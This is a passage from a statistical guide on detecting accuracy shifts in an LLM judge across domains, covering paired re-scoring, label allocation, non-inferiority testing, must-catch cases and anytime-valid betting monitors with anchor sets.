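Suppose all twenty domains have the same number of labelled answers, and the judge's accuracy falls by four standard errors in one of them. With accuracy near 90% and two separate samples of 50 answers per domain, a standard error is about six points, so the fall is 24 points. The company could look for it in three ways, each with a 5% false alarm rate.

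- Test the average change across all domains. The fall is only 4/√20, or 0.89, standard errors of the average, so the power is 15%.
- Divide each domain's change by its standard error, square the results and add them up. This is a chi-square test, which raises an alarm if the total exceeds 31.4. Its power is 65%.
- Test only the domain with the largest change, using the Bonferroni threshold of 3.02 standard errors. The power is 84%.

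The ranking depends on how the shift is distributed. In every row of this table, the squared shifts add up to 16, so the chi-square test always has the same power.

| What changed | Average | Chi-square | Largest change with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain, by 4 standard errors | 15% | 65% | 84% |
| Four domains, by 2 each in the same direction | 43% | 65% | 51% |
| All twenty, by 0.89 each in the same direction | 98% | 65% | 29% |
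| Ten up and ten down, by 0.89 each | 5% | 65% | 29% |

The average works well when every domain moves the same way, because the changes add up while much of the noise cancels out. If only one domain moves, the other nineteen just add noise. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel in the chi-square test, but it also adds up the noise from all twenty domains. Looking at the largest change works well when one domain stands out, but can miss small changes spread across many domains.

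*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) works out the general pattern for a large number of domains, p. A chi-square test is close to the best possible if at least about √p domains have changed. Testing the largest result is best if no more than about p^¼ have changed. For twenty domains, these limits are about four and two, which roughly fits the table, although the theory isn't meant for so few domains.

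Between those limits, they recommend a method called higher criticism, which *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* traces to an idea of the statistician John Tukey. It counts how many results exceed each possible cutoff and finds the cutoff where that count is furthest above what chance would produce. This could help a developer who checks hundreds of slices, but like the chi-square test, it shows that something has changed without identifying which slices did.

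A company that can't guess the pattern in advance can test both the average and the largest change, using a 2.5% false alarm rate for each. This gives at least 96% power against the uniform shift in the table and at least 78% against the shift in one domain. For those two patterns, the company loses at most six percentage points of power compared with the better test alone. But if ten domains moved up and ten moved down, the combination would have only about 20% power, compared with 65% for the chi-square test.

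### How partial pooling can hide the worst domain

Partial pooling works badly if only one domain has changed. In the twenty-domain example, the measured changes would typically have an average of 0.2 standard errors and a variance of 1.8. Noise accounts for 1.0 of that variance, which leaves 0.8 for real differences. The formula therefore keeps 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of each domain's distance from the average. For the domain that fell by four standard errors, the estimate becomes

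0.2 + 0.44 × (4 − 0.2) = 1.9.

The estimated fall is now 11 points, although the true fall is 24. Treating the estimated average and variance as exact gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 19 points, which excludes the true fall. If only one of a hundred domains had changed, the estimate would be less than four points and the interval would include zero.

*Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) explains that intervals from partial pooling have the right coverage on average across domains, but not necessarily in each one. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports that partial pooling substantially reduces the mean squared error across subgroups in clinical trials. But this error is also an average, so it can fall while the estimate for the most unusual subgroup gets worse.

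Small domains are more at risk because their estimates are noisier. Suppose true changes vary by about six points, and the standard error is six points for medication and three for tax, which has four times as many answers. The formula then keeps 80% of tax's distance from the average but only 50% of medication's.

The normal distribution causes much of this trouble, because it treats a very large change in one domain as almost impossible. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, study an alternative called the horseshoe prior. It gives each domain its own scale, drawn from a distribution with heavy tails, so a few domains can be far from the rest. The method pulls ordinary domains strongly toward the average but leaves extreme ones nearly alone. For a domain very far from the average, the pull is about

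2s² / (distance from the average).

At ten standard errors, this is only 0.2 standard errors. For a given noise level, a normal prior removes the same fraction of the distance, so its pull is larger for more extreme domains.

Bhadra and Polson compared the horseshoe and normal priors in simulations with 49 areas. When six areas differed greatly from the rest, the horseshoe prior reduced mean squared error to 42% of the raw estimates' error, compared with 66% for the normal prior. When all the areas varied moderately, the normal prior did slightly better, at 38% compared with 43%.

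The horseshoe's error was highest when the unusual areas had moved by about four units, where they were often hard to tell from noise. The horseshoe therefore helps most with shifts that a developer would probably notice anyway. Ranking areas by how little the horseshoe pulls them toward the average also separated unusual areas from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.95.

Researchers have begun to use partial pooling to evaluate AI systems by domain, but *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that it is unclear which model to use and how strongly to pull the estimates together. Until that is settled, a company should report each domain's raw change beside the partially pooled one. If the company already has a reason to expect a different change in medication, such as a new medical rule, it should include that in the model instead of treating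 all domains alike.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

A company can also choose the threshold by comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed shift. Let q be the chance, before testing, that a particular domain has shifted, and let L be how many times more likely the measured result is if it has shifted than if it hasn't. The company should investigate if

q × L × (cost of a miss) > (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm).

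If missing a shift is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should investigate whenever the updated chance of a shift exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%.

The alarm threshold can be much looser than the rules in other fields. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) selects a patient subgroup for treatment only if partial pooling shows a sufficiently high probability of benefit. That is sensible before treating people, but a company that required a high probability of drift before investigating the medication domain would ignore most early signs of a problem.

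To convert the rule into a p-value threshold, suppose a real shift is a fall of four standard errors and the measured fall is z standard errors. Then L is e^(4z − 8). If 1% of domains shift in a typical update and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should investigate when the one-sided p-value is below 0.015. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold drops to 0.0008.

The number of domains doesn't appear in this rule. If each alarm leads to a separate check of one domain, the costs add up across domains, and testing nineteen others doesn't make a check of medication less worthwhile. The number can matter indirectly if the company expects about one domain to shift per update, because q is then smaller when there are more domains. It matters directly if any alarm blocks the whole update, because the cost then depends on whether there is at least one false alarm,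 and the Bonferroni correction limits the probability of that. If the company instead requires evidence that every domain meets a minimum standard, the correction isn't needed, because testing more domains makes a bad update less likely to pass.

### Screening first and confirming with fresh labels

A company can limit the harm from false alarms by testing in two rounds. It first tests all twenty domains at the uncorrected 5% level. It then labels new answers only in the domains that raised an alarm, and confirms a shift if the new sample also shows a significant change in the same direction. It can keep using the old judge in those domains until the second round is finished.

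If nothing has changed, each domain has a 5% chance of an alarm in the first round and a 2.5% chance of a false confirmation in the second. The chance of at least one false confirmation across twenty domains is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.025)²⁰ = 2.5%.

If each second sample is as large as the first, the two rounds have a 96% chance of confirming a shift of four standard errors, compared with 84% for a single round with a Bonferroni correction. When nothing has changed, the company rechecks an average of one domain per update, which adds 5% to its labelling. A single round would need about 42% more labels in every domain to reach the same 96% chance.

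Catching smaller shifts requires a looser first round. Suppose accuracy falls by 2.5 standard errors, or 15 points. The company could flag every domain with a p-value below 0.20, then retest those domains with samples twice as large and a stricter 1% level.

| Method | Chance of finding the shift | Chance of any false confirmation | Labels, relative to one ordinary round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round with Bonferroni | 30% | 5% | 100% |
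| One round with Bonferroni and larger samples | 47% | 5% | 140% |
| Loose screen, then confirmation | 74% | 2% | about 140% |

The two-round design does better because it uses the extra labels on domains that already look suspicious. It also fits Pawitan and Sjölander's view that a discovery should remain provisional until new evidence confirms it. But the false alarm rates hold only if the company fixes both thresholds in advance and doesn't keep drawing new samples until one gives the result it wants. Each later update also brings new chances for a false alarm, which these figures don't include.

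## How many labelled examples does each domain need, and where should they go?

To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% in one domain, a company needs about 200 labelled answers graded by the old judge and another 200 graded by the new one. If both judges grade the same answers, about 76 to 107 are usually enough, and people only have to label those on which the judges disagree, perhaps 8 to 15. Showing that a new judge is good enough in every domain takes far more labelled answers, because the more domains there are, the more likely a sound judge is to fail in at least one by chance.

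### Grading the same answers twice

The textbook formula for comparing two separate samples gives 199 answers per sample, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. A Bonferroni correction for ten domains raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81, which increases the number to 338. Ten domains with two samples each would then need 6,760 labels, but the company has 1,000.

Paired re-scoring removes much of the noise. Each answer counts as +1 if its verdict went from wrong to right, −1 if it went from right to wrong, and 0 if it stayed the same. If a share f of the verdicts flip and accuracy changes by d, the company needs

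n = [1.96√f + 0.84√(f − d²)]² / d²

answers. The table applies this to a fall from 90% to 80%.

| Design | Answers |
|---|---|
| Two separate samples | 199 in each |
| Two separate samples, corrected for ten domains | 338 in each |
| Paired, 10% of verdicts flip, all for the worse | 76 |
| Paired, 12% flip for the worse and 2% for the better | 107 |
| The same, corrected for ten domains | 183 |

Pairing helps most when the two judges make mostly the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, 26% of the verdicts would flip, and the company would still need only one set of answers, but that set would have to contain about 200. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the formula for separate samples. Kotawala also warns that standard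 power calculators can give too small a sample. With three of the five tools and formulas compared, applying the usual adjustment for pairing would give 515 items in a case that required 1,028.

### Ten flips on medication

Suppose the company tries another new judge on its 1,000 labelled answers, and 70 verdicts flip.

| | Answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
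| Medication | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Other nine domains | 950 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 0.28 |

The pooled test does not detect the fall in accuracy from 90% to 89%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) estimates the smallest change that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting as about 2.8√(f/n), where f is the share of answers that flip and n is the number of answers. With 70 flips in 1,000 answers, that is 2.3 points, so a one-point fall is much too small to detect reliably.

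A simple exact test is enough for the medication result. If the new judge were neither better nor worse on medication, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all ten going the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.005. If the two judges had been tested on separate samples of 50, scores of 45 and 35 correct would give a p-value of about 0.012, and the corrected test would miss the failure.

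The exact test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level, as *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out. With a correction for ten domains, it needs nine. On 50 medication answers, six flips are a fall of 12 points and nine are a fall of 18.

The test needs more flips if some go the other way. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models in Iraqi Arabic, calculates the expected share of flips in one direction needed for 80% power: about 91% with nine flips, 84% with 15, and 77% with 25.

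Some flips are noise. Zhang and Yang ran each version of their judges twice on the same research proposals, and the older Mistral changed 38% of its top-30% selections between runs. The differences between versions were larger than this noise for all three models, but a team that ran each version only once couldn't have known that. Noise should produce about as many flips in each direction, so it makes a real shift harder to detect without causing extra false alarms.

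The exception is when the company tuned the old judge's prompt on the same answers. The old judge will then look better on them than it really is, and many flips will seem to be for the worse. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) therefore budgets separately for the labels used to build a panel of judges and the labels used to decide which panel to deploy.

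### Labelling only the flips

If both judges give an answer the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the answer doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If they give different pass/fail verdicts, exactly one of them is right. The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips, so people need to label only the flips. In the earlier table, the 107 paired answers would need about 15 labels, and the 183 would need about 26.

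*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses this approach to test each new version of a model automatically. If at most 10% of predictions change and a team wants to measure the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability, the system needs predictions on about 21,900 items but labels for only 2,188. Labelling those items would take about three hours at five seconds each, although a pharmacist checking a medication answer would need much longer per label.

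For example, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap judge that returns a verdict with probabilities and no explanation. The two judges disagreed on 69 of 350 JudgeBench items. A person who couldn't see their verdicts or the benchmark's labels sided with GPT-6 on 57 items and with JEV on one, and reached no decision on 11. JEV is therefore less accurate by 56/350, or 16 percentage points, and the items on which the judges agreed don't affect that difference.

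This makes small shifts practical to detect. To detect a fall from 90% to 87% with two separate samples, the company would need to label about 1,770 answers in each. If 6% of verdicts flip from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, a paired test needs about 780 answers, which the company can take from its logs, and only the roughly 70 whose verdicts flipped need labels.

The labels also show the direction of the errors.

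| Change of verdict | Answer is good | Answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Fail to pass | A false fail disappears | A new false pass |
| Pass to fail | A new false fail | A false pass disappears |

If all ten medication flips go from fail to pass, the labels show that the new judge now passes ten bad answers that the old one caught.

The method works best for pass/fail verdicts. With three or more classes, both judges can be wrong in different ways, so some flips are neither gains nor losses. With scores from 0 to 100, nearly every score may change a little, in which case people would have to label nearly every example.

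Flips are also harder to label than other answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' riddle study, native speakers found this with answers on which the two AI judges disagreed. The company should spend some of its savings on a second labeller, and neither labeller should know which judge gave which verdict.

The biggest limitation is that flips can't show how accurate either judge is. If both judges pass the same dangerous answer, nobody looks at it. To measure accuracy, the company also has to label a random sample of answers the judges agree on, and weight each group by its size. *VersionRAG* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions about documents that change over time, used a similar design. It compared a judge's verdicts on 17,377 answers with those of another automatic method, then used hand checks of 306 answers, some from each combination of verdicts. After weighting, it estimated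 that the judge was wrong on 2.5% of the answers it accepted and 5.5% of those it rejected.

In the medication example, the company could estimate the new judge's overall accuracy to within about five points by labelling the 70 flips and a random 100 of the other 930 answers. To estimate its accuracy on medication alone, the company would need a similar random sample from that domain.

### Dividing labels between domains

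Proportional allocation divides the labels according to each domain's share of users' questions, so medication gets 50 of 1,000 labels and tax gets 200. Equal allocation gives each of the ten domains 100.

| | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|
| Medication answers | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of detecting a ten-point fall on medication | 38% | 94% |
| Standard error for medication accuracy | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
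| Standard error for tax accuracy | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error for average accuracy | 0.95 points | 1.01 points |

(The detection figures assume a paired test at the uncorrected 5% level, with all flips for the worse.)

Labelling the same number of examples in each domain makes the overall average only slightly less precise here. The company still has to weight each domain by its real share of traffic when it calculates the average, or the result won't reflect how people use the product. The loss of precision is greater if a few domains make up most of the traffic. A compromise is to give every domain a minimum number of labels and divide the rest in proportion to traffic.

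If people label only the answers on which the two judges' verdicts differ, the company can have both judges grade several hundred answers in every domain, since running the judges is cheap. Domains with more of these disagreements then get more labels.

Two domains with the same number of labelled answers may have very different numbers of bad ones, and only bad answers can show whether a judge is too lenient. If 40% of medication answers are bad but only 10% of cooking answers are, labelling 100 in each domain yields about 40 bad medication answers and 10 bad cooking answers. To measure leniency equally well in both, the company would need to label four times as many cooking answers as medication answers. That may not be worthwhile, because a bad recipe usually does less harm than bad medication advice.

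Within a domain, the judge's own scores can guide which answers people label. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) groups answers with similar judge scores and compares ways to divide labels among the groups. It recommends starting with proportional allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size. Giving more labels to groups where the judge seemed uncertain reduced the mean squared error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, by up to 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one system. For that system, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top group were good, so the method cut the group's labels from 25 to 5, although human graders rejected 23% of those answers. If a judge became too lenient on medication, the same method could assign too few labels to the answers it wrongly passes.

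### Combining human labels with the judge's scores

Stratified prediction-powered inference uses the judge's verdicts on unlabelled answers to make a small set of human labels go further. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the answers into groups, or strata, which could be domains. In each one, the estimated share of good answers is

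human pass rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers).

The second term corrects for an unrepresentative labelled sample. If the judge passes a higher proportion of the labelled answers than of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample was probably too easy, and the estimate moves down. The weight λ is larger where the judge's verdicts track the human labels more closely. The method then averages the estimates from all strata, weighting each by its stratum's share.

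On a set of multilingual summaries, 300 human labels with this method gave about the same precision as 600 without it. Fisch and colleagues grouped the summaries by the judge's scores, and Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit may come from such grouping. In Liu and colleagues' main tests, once they divided answers into ten groups by score, even the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1–5%.

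The method is designed for the overall average, and its benefit can be smallest in the domain that matters most. With plenty of unlabelled answers and the best λ, each human label is as informative as 1/(1 − r²) labels used without the judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the cancellation example, the old judge passed all 30 good medication answers and 5 of the 20 bad ones, so r² is about 0.64 and the 50 labels are as informative as about 140. The new judge passes 15 of the 20 bad answers, which lowers r² to about 0.17 and makes the 50 labels as informative as about 60.

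These figures concern the share of the assistant's answers that are good. The method can't reduce the number of labels needed to measure the judge's error, because unlabelled answers contain no information about that error. Its confidence intervals are also guaranteed only for large samples, and 50 labels in a domain may be too few.

### Why "no significant change" is not enough

If the new judge's accuracy on medication has fallen by ten points, a paired test on 50 answers will miss the fall 62% of the time, even if every changed verdict goes from right to wrong. A company that accepts a new judge whenever the test finds no significant fall will therefore often accept a bad one.

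A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new judge is not too much less accurate than the old one. The company first chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy it would accept, such as five points. It then calculates a confidence interval for the loss and accepts the judge only if the whole interval is below the margin. With too few labels, the interval is wide and the judge fails.

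Li and colleagues show how much this caution can matter. They had JEV decide easy cases and sent uncertain ones to GPT-6, using about 100 labelled items to set how confident JEV had to be to decide a case itself. When they set this threshold by measured accuracy alone, the combination had about a 45% chance of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be acceptable reduced that chance to about 5%.

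*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses non-inferiority testing to decide whether a judge can replace human graders. The test draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, the judge passes only if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. On a set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as humans, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

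In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that was better than the humans had an 88% chance of passing the test with 100 items. They also suggest running the test separately for different groups of annotators and requiring a pass in each. A company could do the same with domains, but every item needs at least three human labels, so testing 100 items in each of ten domains would require at least 3,000 labels.

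The company also has to decide which earlier judge to compare each new one with. If each update is allowed to lose up to five points against the previous judge, four updates could lose nearly 20 points in total without failing a test. Comparing every new judge with the original avoids this, if the original was good enough.

### When every domain must pass

Suppose the company deploys a new judge only if it passes a non-inferiority test in all ten domains, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a loss as large as the margin. The company doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because a judge that is unacceptable on medication passes the medication test at most 5% of the time, so it can't pass all ten tests more often than that.

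The problem is that good judges fail. If each test has 80% power, a judge that hasn't changed at all passes all ten with probability

0.8¹⁰ = 11%.

For an 80% chance of passing all ten, each test needs a power of 0.8^(1/10), or 97.8%. If the judge's true accuracy hasn't changed, the number of answers per domain is about

n = (1.645 + z)² × f / margin²,

where f is again the share of verdicts that flip, and z is 0.84 for 80% power and 2.01 for 97.8%. The table assumes that 10% of verdicts flip.

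| Margin | Answers per domain for 80% power in one domain | Answers per domain for an 80% chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 | 130 |
| 5 points | 250 | 530 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,490 |

A five-point margin in all ten domains requires about 5,300 answers. If people label only the flips, they need about 530 labels, roughly half as many as the company already has. The company could reduce this to about 170 by keeping the five-point margin for medication and using a ten-point margin elsewhere. The figures for ten-point margins are rough because they rest on only about 13 flips per domain.

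An absolute standard requires many more labels. To show that accuracy is above 85% when it is really 90%, the company needs about 280 labels for one domain. For an 80% chance of passing in all ten, it needs about 570 in each, or 5,700 in total. It can't label only the flips, because it also has to know how often both judges are wrong. A reasonable compromise is to require an absolute standard for medication and perhaps one or two other high-risk domains, and a comparison with the old judge in the rest.

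The same arithmetic applies to Omar and colleagues' test. If a judge better than the humans has an 88% chance of passing in each of ten groups, it has a 28% chance of passing in all ten. With 200 items per group, its chance of passing in each group is 98% in their simulations, which gives an 82% chance of passing in all ten.

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, describes a system with a similar rule for choosing which AI model answers users. The system excludes any model that scores below the minimum on even one legal or security criterion, however high its total score. But Dussert used only 49 cases, across five criteria, to check the judges that assign these scores. Even ten correct verdicts out of ten on one criterion would be consistent with a true accuracy of 69%.

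The company can also use the new judge only in the domains where it passes and keep the old one elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found a different best judge on each of the three datasets they compared, so a mixture may be more accurate than either judge alone. But if the new judge is unacceptable in several domains, it has a 5% chance of wrongly passing in each one, so the company may want a stricter threshold.

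### Must-catch cases

A must-catch case is an answer so clearly bad that any acceptable evaluator should fail it. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses such cases to check 21 AI evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators had raised so many false alarms that analysts couldn't find the real problems. When the vendor of one judge model released an upgrade, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time establishing that the product hadn't changed.

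MagicSchool made most of the evaluators more lenient. It rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear and serious problems would fail, and for 16 evaluators it required several runs of the judge to agree before an answer failed. To check that the evaluators hadn't become too lenient, the team wrote 570 must-catch cases, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. The final versions caught all of them. Before the changes, the evaluator for mathematical errors had caught only 73% of its cases.

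A perfect score is weaker evidence when there are few cases. If a judge catches all n cases, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is 0.025^(1/n).

| Cases, all caught | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 12 | 73.5% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 79 | 95.4% |
| 368 | 99% |

A judge that misses one in ten such cases would still have a 28% chance of catching all 12 in the smallest set.

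These limits apply only to cases like those in the set. MagicSchool's cases were synthetic and deliberately unambiguous, so they don't show much about how the evaluators handle borderline answers. The team also used them to choose the final versions of the evaluators, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than perfect scores on new cases would be. A judge that marks every answer as failing would also catch every case, so MagicSchool used a separate set of 2,482 test cases to measure how often each evaluator flagged a problem.

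A company updating its judge can first test it on must-catch cases. For example, pharmacists could write 50 medication answers with dangerous doses or missed interactions, and the company could run every new judge on them at almost no cost. If the old judge caught all 50 and the new one misses any, the company should find out why before deploying it. But a perfect score can't replace a test on real answers, where the mistakes are usually less obvious.

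### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval for a proportion is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For 12 cases caught out of 12, it runs from 100% to 100%, as though the judge could never miss one. The Wilson interval is usually more accurate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is a little wider and always has at least 95% coverage when the items are independent.

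| Result | Usual | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% | 78% to 97% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 73.5% to 100% |

The exact interval is the safer choice for deciding whether a judge passes, and the Wilson interval is fine for most reports.

All three are too narrow if the answers aren't independent. The formula for the effective number of judges in a panel also applies here. If the 50 medication answers came from ten conversations with five answers each, and the correlation within a conversation were 0.3, they would be worth about 23 independent answers. *Qistas* accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related items instead of single items. The simplest solution is to take one answer from each conversation.

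Intervals can also be too narrow if early results determine where later labels go. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used a first batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest, then pooled both batches. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. *Qistas* fixes its sample sizes in advance and marks any group with fewer than 25 pairs as "insufficient sample". A company could adopt the same rule, as long as it keeps the old judge in any domain marked this way.

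## How can a shift in one domain be caught while the judge is in use?

A company can catch a shift in one domain by having the judge keep re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled answers from every domain. The company also needs a statistical test that stays reliable however often someone checks the results. Comparing the old and new judges before a planned update doesn't cover every change, because a provider can alter the model behind a rented judge without telling customers.

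### Why daily testing causes false alarms

Repeated tests raise the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many domains does. If the judge hasn't changed and the company tests its accuracy on fresh answers every day at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm over a month is 79%.

Adding each day's answers to the earlier ones slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Consecutive tests then share most of their data, but each is still another chance to be wrong. *[EDGE] A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), which presents a test for medical risk models, reports a false alarm rate of 21% after ten such checks at the 5% level. Using a 0.5% level instead reduced the rate to 3%, but this requires the company to fix the number of checks in advance. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test repeated indefinitely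 will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is stable.

*Who Drifted* tested a common monitoring method, a rolling z-test, which compares a judge's recent scores with a baseline. The test ran after every new observation, up to about 240 times per stream. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams with no change, and on 67% of such streams in a second dataset. In the streams with a change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change occurred.

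### Betting that the judge has changed

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter when or how often the company checks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets that the judge has got worse. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the bettor shouldn't expect a profit, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

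Suppose the judge normally gets 10% of medication answers wrong. Each time it re-scores a labelled answer, let x be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The bettor's wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(x − 0.1)).

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing the verdict. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) gives the general form of this rule. If λ is 2.22, a wrong verdict triples the bettor's wealth and a right one cuts it by 22%. At the normal error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, or 1, so the bet is fair.

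The company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit on false alarms. If the judge hasn't changed, Ville's inequality guarantees that

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces this result to the mathematician Jean Ville's work in 1939. The result holds because the game is fair. If a large number of bettors play and each stops on reaching 20 units, their average wealth stays at one unit. If more than 5% of them reached 20, their money alone would push the average above one.

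If the judge's error rate on medication rises to 30%, the wealth grows by about 17% per verdict and reaches 20 after about 23 verdicts on average. With a separate bettor for each of ten domains, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 20 to 200. Because the wealth grows exponentially, this adds only about 15 verdicts. In practice the company doesn't know the new error rate, so it has to set each bet from earlier results, and detecting the shift takes longer.

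### Has the product changed, or the judge?

When the average score on a company's dashboard falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, describes a system for telling the two apart. Li tested it on 1,498 summaries of online posts and 1,498 chatbot answers. The chatbot answers covered six topics, and people had rated them on five rubrics such as helpfulness and correctness.

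To monitor the product, a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every answer, and a stronger, more expensive one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random sample. The strong judge's scores are used to correct the cheap judge's errors, as in prediction-powered inference. For each combination of rubric and topic, a separate betting test checks whether the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 30 combinations and a 10% limit on false alarms, the alarm threshold for each test is 30/0.1, or 300.

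Li then simulated a decline in helpfulness on creative tasks alone, using answers that the strong judge had scored low but the cheap judge had scored high. The table shows how often the system detected the decline, compared with a version that pooled all six topics.

| Decline | Answers the strong judge scores | Found by pooled monitor | Found by separate monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 0% | 2% |
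| Mild | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 0% | 73% |
| Severe | 20% | 32% | 88% |
| Severe | 30% | 42% | 95% |

The other five topics diluted the mild decline, so the pooled monitor never detected it. Separate monitors detected it in most runs, but only when the strong judge scored enough answers. The detection rates are a rough guide, because Li built the mild decline from 21 existing answers and the severe one from a single answer.

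To monitor the strong judge, Li's system uses an anchor set, a fixed set of answers with frozen human labels. At regular intervals the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor, and the system calculates

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2.

For each rubric, one bettor bets that the average gap has risen since monitoring began, which would mean the judge has become more lenient. Another bets that it has fallen. With ten bettors, the threshold is 10/0.1, or 100.

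The anchors are old answers, so a decline in the product can't affect their scores. An alarm on the anchors therefore points to the judge. An alarm from the product monitor is ambiguous, since a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores. The system attributes that alarm to the product only if no anchor alarm follows within a set number of further answers, called the guard window. If both the product and the judge have changed, the system attributes the alarm to the judge, and the team has to recheck the product with a judge it trusts.

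### How well the anchors worked

Li tested a real version change by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300 answers in each stream of 1,200. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by 0.02 to 0.07, on four of the five chatbot rubrics.

| Anchors | Re-scoring frequency | Re-scorings after the change | Detected, chatbot answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
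| 50 | Every 20 answers | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Every 8 answers | about 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5 answers | 180 | 100% | 83% |

(The 100% probably includes a couple of false alarms before the change. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 97%.)

Li changed the number of anchors and the re-scoring frequency together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Frequency probably affects speed more, because each re-scoring gives the bettors one new observation whether the anchor comes from a set of 50 or 200. Even with the most frequent re-scoring, the median delay on chatbot answers was 498 answers, or about 100 re-scorings.

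The product monitor looks only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it, and this test is weak evidence of whether the system identifies the right cause. Li therefore also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two scores. With a guard window of 50 answers, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. With a window of 300, it did so in 10. On summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, wrong attributions fell from 5 to 0.

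Re-scoring anchors too rarely can make the system misidentify the cause of a shift as well as detect it late. In a test with a large artificial drop in the judge's scores, Li used 50 anchors and re-scored one every 20 answers. The product monitor raised an alarm long before the anchors triggered one, and the system attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. It never made this error with 200 anchors and a re-scoring every five answers.

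The anchor test raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams, below its 10% limit. Page–Hinkley, a classical method for detecting changes, also kept false alarms low after Li calibrated it on 60 unchanged streams. But it detected the Gemini version change in only 8% of runs on chatbot answers and 40% on summaries.

### What separate anchors for each topic would cost

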